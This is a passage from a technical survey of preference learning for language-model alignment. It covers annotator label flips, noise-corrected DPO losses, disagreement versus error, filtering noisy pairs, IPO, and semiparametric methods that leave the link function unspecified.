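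The symbol sg means that training treats the term in brackets as a constant. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference and scoring D above C. The DPO version also limits the margin to a fixed range and computes it with a slowly updated copy of the policy, because the loss became unstable without these restrictions.

For their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had rated the responses. They called one preference stronger than another if the difference between its two ratings was larger. They created twice as many comparisons as there were preferences, discarded the ratings, and trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One sampling method, iterative sampling, made every preference the stronger one in the same number of comparisons. The other method drew pairs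 of preferences at random, so strong preferences were the stronger one in more comparisons than weak preferences were.

With iterative sampling, the 3-billion-parameter model predicted held-out preferences about 8 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline. It gained accuracy on close pairs and lost some on lopsided ones. With random sampling, the model was less accurate, but its reward gaps followed the rating differences more closely. It also had the best overall score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. A developer would therefore choose iterative sampling to predict the winner of close comparisons, and random sampling to get reward gaps that better match the rating differences.

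DPO with the true rating differences as margins did worse than the new method, even though it received more information. The new method's comparisons came from those same differences, so extra information cannot explain its advantage. A plausible reason is that the margins are in different units. A rating difference of 2 has no natural equivalent in DPO's reward, which depends on $\beta$ and the policy's probabilities, whereas a margin taken from another pair is already in the reward's units. The new method's loss, with its moving margins and constant terms, is not the likelihood of any model of how annotators choose, so its success is not evidence for a particular link function.

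### Different scales and higher costs

Annotators who agree about quality may still use grades differently. In the expert aesthetic judgments used in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' mean ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their ratings at the ends of the five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators agreed more in pairwise comparisons, where their rank correlations with the group's consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923, compared with 0.714 to 0.870 for ratings.

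Annotators also varied in how often they declared ties, from never to 25.7% of comparisons. If all pairs were evenly matched, these rates would correspond to Rao–Kupper thresholds of 0 and 0.53. A model with one shared threshold would attribute the difference between two annotators' tie rates to the responses they judged. Annotators who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, which suggests that they declared some ties where other annotators could see a difference.

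An ordered logit can give each annotator separate thresholds if the dataset identifies the annotators and contains enough judgments from each. This works better for a small team of experts than for a public leaderboard, where many visitors vote only a few times. Asking annotators which of two preferences is stronger avoids numerical scales, but they have to read four responses, and often two prompts, to give a single binary answer. The same effort could yield two ordinary comparisons.

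Whether grades are worth collecting therefore depends on which pairs a developer has. For close pairs, by the calculation above, five grades provide only about 14% more information than a forced choice that follows the annotator's impression. If forced choices on ties are coin flips, a tie button helps much more, because it doubles the information in each judgment of equal responses. An experiment could settle this by having the same annotators judge the same pairs with and without a tie button, then training a Bradley–Terry model with half-wins and a Rao–Kupper model on the resulting labels. A difference between the two models would reflect the link function, since both would be trained on the same tie labels.

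## The case for modeling label noise

Ties and grades let annotators report a weak preference, but they don't correct for a strong preference that an annotator records the wrong way round after misreading a response, losing concentration or clicking the wrong button. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the worse response approaches zero as the score gap grows. At a gap of 6, it is about one in 400, but if annotators record 5% of their choices in reverse, about one in 19 recorded choices will favor the worse response. Fitting a reward model without accounting for these errors moves the scores closer together. Adding one parameter, the flip rate, can remove this distortion while keeping the logistic link for the choice that annotators intended.

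### How random flips change the link

Let $p$ be the probability that an annotator intends to choose A, and $\eta$ the flip rate. The annotator records A after intending A and not slipping, or after intending B and slipping, so the recorded probability is

$$q = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p .$$

If $p = \sigma(d)$ for a score gap $d$, the link for recorded choices runs from $\eta$ to $1-\eta$ instead of from 0 to 1. For a flip rate of 10%:

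| Intended probability | Recorded probability | Intended log-odds | Recorded log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.0% | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 70.0% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 82.0% | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Randomly flipping 10% of labels shrinks large log-odds by a greater proportion than small ones. The log-odds fall by 23% at an intended probability of 75% and by 54% at 99%, and the recorded log-odds never exceed $\log 9$, or 2.20, however wide the score gap. The learned scores can absorb the scale of the judges' noise because it changes all log-odds by the same factor, but no single rescaling can correct for the flips.

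*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that allowed for label noise while training simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. It assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers uniformly at random, because people still make some errors even when the difference between two clips is extreme. Half of all random answers match the intended choice, so this is equivalent to a 5% flip rate, and the predicted probability of choosing the better clip levels off at 95%. The simulated judges in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for the same kind of learning, also choose by a logistic rule and then reverse the choice with a fixed probability.

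Estimates of the flip rate should keep these two steps apart, because the logistic rule alone produces many choices of the worse response. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model without any flips differed from the noiseless order in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons.

### Three corrected losses

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares three ways to use a known flip rate. Let $d$ be the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser, and let $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$ be the ordinary loss. The formulas apply to both reward models and DPO.

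$$\text{noise-aware likelihood: } -\log\big[(1-\eta)\,\sigma(d) + \eta\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

$$\text{unbiased loss: } \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(d) - \eta\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\eta}$$

$$\text{smoothed loss: } (1-\eta)\,\ell(d) + \eta\,\ell(-d)$$

The noise-aware likelihood puts the flip rate into the link, so its loss is lowest when the predicted frequency of recorded choices matches the observed frequency. The unbiased loss subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label, chosen so that the result, averaged over random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the intended label. Chowdhury and colleagues call DPO with this loss robust DPO. The smoothed loss is the soft-label loss from the discussion of grades, with $q = 1-\eta$ for every pair. Practitioners call it label smoothing, or conservative DPO when they use it in DPO.

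The table shows the gap each loss would learn for a single pair with unlimited judgments and a true flip rate of 10%.

| Loss | Intended 75% | Intended 99% |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 2.11 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Unbiased | 1.10 | 4.60 |
| Smoothed | 0.66 | 1.47 |

Label smoothing moves the scores further from the truth because it pulls label frequencies toward 1/2, and flips have already pulled them in that direction. With one label per pair, smoothing still limits overconfidence by capping the score gap at 2.20, but it does not correct for flips.

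Chowdhury and colleagues object that the noise-aware likelihood is also a biased estimate of the clean loss. The loss value is biased, but the scores that minimize the loss are correct, as the table shows. In practice, the two exact corrections differ in how they handle a label that contradicts the model's scores. Suppose the recorded winner currently scores 5 points below the recorded loser, probably because the annotator slipped. The gradient with respect to the score gap has magnitude 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 1.12 under the unbiased loss, but only 0.05 under the noise-aware likelihood, which treats the label as a likely error.

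The unbiased loss adds $\eta/(1-2\eta)$ to the gradient that pushes the reward gap toward each label, right or wrong, and relies on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones. This addition stays constant however wide the gap becomes, so a flexible network that sees each pair once can reduce the loss indefinitely by widening gaps.

Flips also make each label less informative. In the error bound of Chowdhury and colleagues, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 6 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. For evenly matched responses, no method can avoid this increase, because the Fisher information in a recorded choice shrinks by the same factor.

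### Estimating the flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and propose tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The held-out labels contain flips too, so the developer must score each candidate rate by how well $\eta + (1-2\eta)\sigma(d)$ predicts the recorded choices. Training labels are unsuitable for this because a large network can memorize the flips. The developer must also assume that the rate is below one half, because reversing the sign of every score and replacing $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ leaves the predictions unchanged.

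Easy pairs, which have a large reward gap, provide nearly all of the evidence for distinguishing label flips from a larger noise scale. For small gaps, a 10% flip rate has nearly the same effect as reducing the slope of the logistic link by a fifth. At a gap of 1, the two curves predict 68.5% and 69.0%, and telling them apart would take more than 30,000 judgments of one such pair. At a gap of 3, they predict 86.2% and 91.7%. A dataset of only close pairs therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

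Even with many easy pairs, the estimate depends on intended choices being logistic. Causes other than label flips can also make the curve level off at 90%. For example, if 10% of annotators hold the opposite preferences to the rest and nobody slips, the share of A choices is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, the same as with a 10% flip rate. One label per pair from an anonymous annotator cannot distinguish these cases. Repeated judgments by the same person could, because a person's preferences mostly stay the same from one occasion to the next, while slips vary.

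Overlapping annotations offer another route. If every pair has one intended answer and annotators slip independently, annotators $j$ and $k$ agree with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(1-2\eta_j)(1-2\eta_k).$$

Three annotators give three pairwise agreement rates, which are enough to solve for their three flip rates. For example, agreement rates of 86%, 77% and 74% imply flip rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. But if some responses are close in quality, so that the annotators' intended choices vary at random, agreement above chance shrinks by the same factor for every pair of annotators. The same agreement rates then fit flip rates of 0%, 5.6% and 16.7%. Agreement rates can therefore be used to rank the annotators by reliability, but not to determine how often the best one errs.

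### How often annotators disagree

Agreement between annotators varies greatly with the task. Human annotators agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs for *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, while InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. People who judged the persuasiveness of arguments for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed 56.0% of the time. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among three raters on 400 comparisons of dementia-care dialogue. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

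If slips caused all the disagreement, a 72.6% agreement rate would imply a flip rate of 16%, and a 56.0% rate would imply 33%. People are unlikely to misclick twice as often when they judge persuasiveness, so most of the difference must come from the task. The 20–40% preference noise that *ROPO* (2024) cites from earlier studies is also not a pure flip rate, because it includes ambiguous preferences as well as incorrect ones.

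When the same person compares the same two responses twice, a change in their choice can't come from disagreement between people. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% for pairs they had first graded "much better" and 58.6% for pairs they had graded "slightly better".

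If every "much better" pair had a certain and stable intended answer, 73.9% consistency would imply a flip rate of about 15%. With 46 such comparisons, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%, and a participant who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent. Still, even strong preferences shifted within three days, so stable differences of taste cannot explain all disagreement between people.

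Asking annotators to review their choices may not catch the errors. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two chatbot responses and then justify their choice. On 200 trials, the justification page showed the response they had rejected as their choice, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. This suggests that an annotator who had clicked the wrong button would often defend the recorded answer, but the figure is not a flip rate, because the swap came after the choice.

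### What injected flips do

Reward models keep most of their accuracy when researchers reverse labels at random to create a known flip rate. In an early experiment, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found little effect until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. Wu repeated the experiment on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data with two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap shrank much sooner, halving at 16% reversed labels for DeBERTa and at 33% for Gemma.

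The link formula broadly predicts both findings. A flip rate $\eta$ below one half doesn't change the majority answer, so it preserves the order, but it shrinks every gap to at most $1-2\eta$ times its original size. With unlimited data, gaps should therefore halve by the time the flip rate reaches 25%. DeBERTa fits this prediction but Gemma does not, perhaps because neither network reaches the scores that unlimited training data would produce.

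Language models trained on noisy preferences follow a similar pattern. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that adding 10 points of noise lowers performance by less than 10 points at noise rates below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points at rates above 40%. The $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule would suggest this acceleration, because moving from 10% to 20% flips raises the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 1.8, while moving from 40% to 45% raises it by a factor of 4.

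Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the corrections on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They reversed a share of 19,852 UltraFeedback labels and gave the unbiased and smoothed losses the true share. Their own method, RW-DPO, estimates a separate reliability for each comparison. A reward model compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of ordinary DPO trained on the unreversed labels, so a 50% win rate means the policy matched this baseline.

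| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Unbiased loss | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Smoothed loss | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The unbiased loss recovered part of what DPO lost, and smoothing made results worse, which agrees with the calculation for unlimited data. By the $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ rule, the dataset with 30% reversed labels carries only about as much information as 3,200 clean comparisons, so even an exact correction was unlikely to restore everything. RW-DPO's advantage is harder to attribute to the reversed labels, because it also beat ordinary DPO when none were reversed, with a win rate of 52.8%. It may have corrected errors already present in UltraFeedback or helped by fitting ambiguous comparisons less closely.

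Chowdhury and colleagues found a larger benefit under easier conditions. They had GPT-2 write positive film reviews, kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment, and reversed 40% of the labels. The unbiased loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, compared with 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for smoothing. When they trained a separate reward model first, smoothing raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased loss raised it to 0.94. Smoothing can evidently help a reward model even though it shrinks the reward gaps.

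In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, correcting for a constant flip rate improved the size of the score gaps but not the ranking of responses. The reward was linear, so the direction of the weight vector determined the ranking and its length determined the scale. Over flip rates of 10–40%, the unbiased loss, which makes this correction, reduced the average relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.406. The average angle between the estimated and true weights was 0.383 for both DPO and the unbiased loss. A developer who uses the reward model only for best-of-N sampling would therefore gain little from the correction.

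### Disagreement that is not error

The main objection to these corrections is that annotators who disagree may both be reporting their preferences accurately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with individual annotations. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to each, often more than one:

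| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The last row refers to mistakes by the language model, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently. In one example of an unclear prompt, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response describes the server's qualities, and the other prints a command prompt. Both interpretations are reasonable, so an annotator could reasonably choose either response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences.

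The pair counts alone do not show that the disagreement is real. With four annotators per pair, as in MultiPref, a flip rate of 5% would produce at least one dissenter on 19% of pairs where all four meant to give the same answer, and a rate of 10% would do so on 34%. The evidence for real disagreement is the causes assigned to the splits, but a reader can find a plausible reason for almost any split, including one caused by a labeling mistake.

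Another way to test for real disagreement is to look for patterns in it. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, 2026) asked ten experts to judge the same 200 pairs of electronic band structures and compared their choices with a numerical score. If two experts' departures from the score were independent errors, occurring at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the two would disagree at a rate of $e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$. The actual rate was lower for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, so the experts tended to depart from the score on the same comparisons.

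Shared difficulty can produce the same pattern, as Okabe and colleagues recognize. Two experts who each err on 20% of comparisons would disagree 32% of the time if all comparisons were equally hard, but only 24% of the time if the errors all fell on half of them. The researchers therefore accounted for difficulty too, and conclude that the experts shared a criterion that the score lacks. Using their noise model, they estimated that about 5% of 3,504 training labels were reversed, while 21% of the votes disagreed with the score. Treating every disagreement with the score as an error would have overstated the flip rate fourfold. The same test would work on any dataset in which several annotators judge the same pairs, although judgments of text differ from judgments of band structures.

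Mistaking disagreement for error exaggerates the learned preference. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A and nobody mislabels. A developer who assumes a flip rate of 10% will infer that 75% prefer A. At an assumed rate of 20%, the inferred share is 83%, and at 30% it is 100%, so the score gap grows without limit. The reward still ranks A above B in each case. Only the strength of the preference is wrong, which matters if the developer wants the reward to reflect how divided people are.

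### Flip rates that vary

Errors may also be more common on close pairs, where a moment's inattention is enough to change the answer. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* seem to support this, since slight preferences were less stable than strong ones. Bradley–Terry already predicts that pattern without any added flips. If annotators always intended to choose the better response and slipped with probability $\sigma(-|d|)$, their recorded choices would follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) analyzes logistic flips of this kind, which are concentrated where the two responses are hardest to separate. A noise model therefore adds something only if the error rate does not fall toward zero as pairs get easier, or falls at a different rate.

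If the flip rate does fall with the score gap, a constant correction will underestimate small gaps and overestimate large ones. Suppose annotators reverse 20% of their choices at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 4. They then record the better response 63.9% of the time at the smaller gap and 96.3% at the larger. A developer who assumes the average flip rate of 11% for both will infer a gap of 0.74 instead of 1. The inferred value for the larger gap will be infinite, because the model cannot predict a rate above 89%.

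Flip rates may depend on more than the score gap. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows two rates that can both vary from pair to pair. If $\eta_A$ is the chance that an annotator who intends A records B, and $\eta_B$ the reverse, then

$$q = (1-\eta_A)\,p + \eta_B\,(1-p).$$

Unequal rates could come from a habit of clicking the response on the left. With $\eta_A = 5\%$ and $\eta_B = 20\%$, labels for two equally good responses would split 57.5% to 42.5%. Showing the responses in random order removes this bias on average. It cannot remove a tendency to choose the longer response by mistake, which looks the same in the data as a real preference for length.

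*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models annotation in two stages. The annotator forms an intention according to the Bradley–Terry model, and outside factors may then reverse it with a probability that depends on features of the pair. Letting the flip probability vary is more realistic than holding it constant, but it makes the model harder to estimate. If 70% of the recorded labels for a pair favor one response, an intended probability of 70% with no flips fits as well as unanimous intentions with 30% flips. The data can separate the two only if the model restricts how flips vary, for instance by using features that affect errors but not preferences. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that, for this kind of reason, estimates of flip probabilities can be brittle in reward modeling.

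RW-DPO weights each comparison by its estimated reliability, with a penalty that keeps most at full weight. It first trains an ordinary DPO policy and then reduces the weight of labels that the policy strongly contradicts. Luo and colleagues prove that when half of all labels are flipped, any such method misjudges whether a single label was flipped with probability at least $1/(1+\exp|d|)$, even if the true score gap $d$ is known. This minimum is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. Guaranteeing that every flip among $n$ comparisons is identified requires gaps of about $\log n$, or 9.9 for the UltraFeedback experiment.

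In that experiment, RW-DPO flagged 30–31% of the flipped labels and 11–13% of the others, so at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped. Flips that follow a pattern are even harder to correct for. When Luo and colleagues tied simulated flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference, the average angle error was 0.591 with DPO, 0.592 with the unbiased loss and only slightly lower, at 0.566, with RW-DPO. Training on correct labels gave an error of 0.153.

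Modeling the annotator is more practical, because each annotator labels many pairs. The formula for recorded choices stays the same, but each annotator has a separate flip rate. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses a related method, the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each annotator's ability from patterns of agreement. When annotators compared how much fear of immigration two texts expressed, the estimated ability was lower on average for two research assistants than for two of the study's authors. The assistants may have made more mistakes, or they may have understood the concept differently from the people who defined it. The model cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that each pair has one correct answer. In a preference dataset, an annotator with unusual tastes would likewise appear unreliable.

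### Filtering noisy pairs

Many developers avoid these modeling problems by removing comparisons that look noisy. Zhang and colleagues note that the published version of HelpSteer2 excludes samples with high disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on "much better" judgments.

Requiring unanimity removes most slips on easy pairs. If annotators intend to choose the better response 99% of the time but 10% of their choices are flipped, a single annotator records the worse response 10.8% of the time. If the developer keeps only pairs on which three annotators agree, the worse response is recorded for 0.2% of the kept pairs. But the filter also exaggerates close preferences. When 70% of recorded choices favor A, three independent annotators agree 37% of the time, and 93% of these unanimous labels favor A.

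Keeping only the pairs on which three annotators agree generally triples the log-odds of each preference. Clean Bradley–Terry data would therefore still have a logistic link, but with a smaller noise scale. If label flips have already made the log-odds nonlinear in the reward difference, tripling them leaves the relationship just as nonlinear. Filtering also changes which pairs the model learns from, since it keeps 97% of pairs with a 99-to-1 preference split but only 25% of evenly split pairs. When the link is wrong, the fitted scores depend on which pairs remain.

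In a grammar-correction experiment, *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept pairs on which three language-model judges agreed and dropped those with a 2–1 split. Four people then judged 50 pairs of each kind and reached a consensus on 62% of the retained pairs and 38% of the discarded ones. Among the pairs with a consensus, the language models' label matched it for 77.4% of those retained and 57.9% of those discarded. The filter removed labels that were little better than chance, but it also discarded pairs on which people had a clear preference that new human labels could have captured.

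Reversing suspicious labels is riskier than dropping them. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the lowest estimated preference strength improved a reward model's performance on validation data. The reversal restored what annotators meant if those labels were mistakes, but if they came from a minority with different tastes, it trained the model on the opposite of what those annotators wanted. Validation data dominated by the majority would have shown the same improvement in either case.

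## The case for leaving the link function unspecified

Tie models, ordered-grade models and corrections for label flips usually still assume a logistic curve, either for the annotator's impression or for the intended choice. A developer who doubts that curve can optimize choice probabilities directly, without converting them into scores, or can keep the scores and train the policy with a method that works for any increasing link.

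### Optimizing the win rate

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replace the reward in the RLHF objective with a function of choice probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response $y$ by the exponential of the average of $\Psi(P(y\succ y'))/\beta$ over $y'$ drawn from $\mu$, and normalizes. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, that average equals the reward of $y$ divided by $\beta$, up to a constant, so RLHF and DPO have the same optimum as this objective.

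The log-odds give great weight to near-certain wins. Raising a response's win probability from 99% to 99.3% increases the log-odds about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. If annotators always prefer A to B, the log-odds are infinite, so the KL penalty has no effect and the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Small samples create the same problem even when annotators are not unanimous overall. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose A 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every observed frequency is 0% or 100%. Reward models also have infinite targets in this case, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that developers regularize these models, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still matters in the reinforcement-learning stage. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize, although stopping training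 early can help. Switching to the probit link would not help, because its inverse is also unbounded.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), sets $\Psi(p) = p$. The policy then maximizes its win rate against responses from $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. The loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

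Each label sets a finite target for the difference between the two log-ratios, and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots it. If a share $p$ of annotators choose A, the targets average $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. The table compares the two methods for a single pair with unlimited judgments. Its entries are log-ratio differences multiplied by $\beta$.

| Share choosing A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 |
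| 75% | 1.10 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | unlimited | 0.50 |

If A and B are the only responses, every annotator prefers A, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$, then IPO gives A a probability of 62%, while DPO gives it 100%.

**IPO avoids the logistic assumption, but it does not estimate a link.** It replaces one fixed transform of the choice probability, the log-odds, with another, the identity. Its loss is proportional to the squared error of a model with a straight-line link, which predicts a probability of one half plus $\beta$ times the difference between the log-ratios. The line does not have to be correct, because IPO's objective, the win rate, is defined for any set of choice probabilities. In the three-way cycle from the first section, every response wins half the time on average against the others, so IPO leaves a uniform reference policy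 unchanged if $\mu$ is also uniform.

Maximizing the win rate differs from maximizing reward. Suppose the logistic link is correct and the opponents all have a score of 0. A response with a score of 4 wins 98.2% of comparisons, and one with a score of 8 wins 99.97%. IPO therefore barely favors the better response, even though the two scores are as far apart as the weaker response's score is from its opponents'. Any strictly increasing link still preserves the order of the responses, because a higher score raises the win rate against every opponent.

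The win rate also depends on the opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the choice probabilities, the sampling distribution and the reference policy. Therefore, even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the sampling scheme can change the policy that IPO learns, though not the one that DPO learns.

The IPO loss matches its objective only if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from $\mu$. $\mu$ must also be able to produce every response that the reference policy can. Otherwise, infinitely many policies can minimize the loss, because the data place no constraint on the missing responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, not how close each probability stays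 to the reference. If both responses became a thousand times less likely, neither the IPO loss nor the DPO loss would change.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with a few possible responses and no prompts. In one problem, with one judgment per pair, response A beat B and C, and B beat C. DPO put all the probability on A at every value of $\beta$, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as $\beta$ grew.

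In another example with four responses, D beat each of the others 75% of the time, A beat B 99% of the time, B beat C 75% of the time, and C beat A 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favored D and DPO favored A. The researchers attribute DPO's choice to the 99% result, but the logistic link alone cannot explain it. When all pairs are compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their expected wins. D has 2.25 expected wins against the other three, and A has 1.49. DPO should therefore also favor D, unless some pairs were compared more often than others or training stopped before reaching the optimum.

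### From an unknown link to a single index

Kallus still assumes that responses have scores, but assumes only that the probability of choosing response A over response B is $F(r_A - r_B)$ for some unknown distribution function $F$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\kappa$. In the earlier objective, the developer set the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ directly, whereas here the developer sets $\kappa$, which determines a corresponding coefficient, $\beta^*$.

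The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is still the reference model reweighted by exponentiated reward. As in the derivation of DPO, the term that depends only on the prompt cancels, so

$$r_A - r_B = \beta^* t^*, \qquad t^* = \log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}.$$

Substituting this into the choice probability gives

$$P(A\succ B) = F(\beta^* t^*) = G(t^*),$$

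where $G$ is another unknown increasing curve. Everything about the prompt and the two responses that affects the choice passes through the single number $t^*$. Econometricians call this a single-index model, and $t$ is the index. If the network can represent the optimal policy, a condition known as realizability, some setting of its weights produces the correct index. The developer can then search for a policy whose index explains the choices through some increasing curve. DPO searches over the same policies but fixes the curve in advance.

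Choices alone cannot determine the scale of the index, because doubling every $t$ and stretching the link function to match leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. With a fixed KL budget, this scale doesn't affect the final policy. Suppose one training run gives three responses scores of 0, 1 and 2, another gives them 0, 2 and 4, and the reference policy is uniform. To use a KL budget of 0.2, the first run needs a KL penalty coefficient of 1.19 and the second needs 2.38. Both then give the three responses probabilities of 11.5%, 26.7% and 61.8%.

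If the unknown link function can stretch large gaps more than small ones, two policies might explain the choices equally well and still differ after calibration to the same KL budget. Kallus therefore adds an identification condition: if an increasing transformation turns one policy's index into the correct index, the two indices must differ only in scale.

The triangle condition shows when this is reasonable. A distortion must preserve how score gaps add up across any three responses, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines through zero. In the straight-line example from the first section, annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C equally often. Those two gaps must therefore be equal, and the gap from A to C must be twice as large as either, whatever the curve. If the rates were 65% and 75%, this triangle alone would not determine the ratio between the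 gaps, because many curves would fit.

Kallus's proof of identification therefore requires at least three possible responses and a wide variety of gaps, including small ones, that combine in triangles. Annotators must be able to encounter all three pairs in each triangle, but the dataset need not contain them. Sampling two responses per prompt can satisfy this requirement, but the resulting dataset may contain no complete triangles. The gaps in a triangle then add up only because the network assigns each response one score, and the estimate of the curve depends on how the network generalizes across prompts.

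### Three training methods

Kallus proposes three training methods, collectively called semiparametric preference optimization. "Semiparametric" means that the scores have a specified structure, while the link can be any increasing function.

For each candidate policy, PSPO (profiled) sorts the comparisons by their index and uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Suppose five comparisons, in order of their index, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means that the annotator chose the first response. The second and third labels fall from 1 to 0, so the method averages them and predicts 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. PSPO then scores the policy by the likelihood of the labels under this curve. In practice, training alternates between fitting the curve and improving the policy.

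Under Kallus's assumptions, PSPO finds the optimal policy given enough data, but with no guarantee of how quickly. A small change in the policy can also reorder the comparisons and alter the fitted curve, which makes the loss surface rough.

**OSPO (orthogonalized) estimates the curve by kernel regression.** To predict the choice probability at an index value $u$, it averages the labels of comparisons with nearby values:

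$$\hat g(u) = \frac{\sum_i K\big((u-t_i)/h\big)\, z_i}{\sum_i K\big((u-t_i)/h\big)}.$$

The label $z_i$ is 1 or 0, the kernel $K$ gives closer comparisons more weight, and $h$ sets the width of the neighborhood. In training, $\hat g$ replaces the logistic function in DPO's likelihood.

Because OSPO has an orthogonality property, a small error in the estimated curve has only a second-order effect on the learned policy, so halving the error cuts its effect to about a quarter. Kallus proves that, with a sufficiently smooth link and a suitable regression method, estimating the curve does not slow the policy's convergence. However, the loss is the same for an index and its negative, which would rank every pair backwards. A final check against the labels determines the correct sign.

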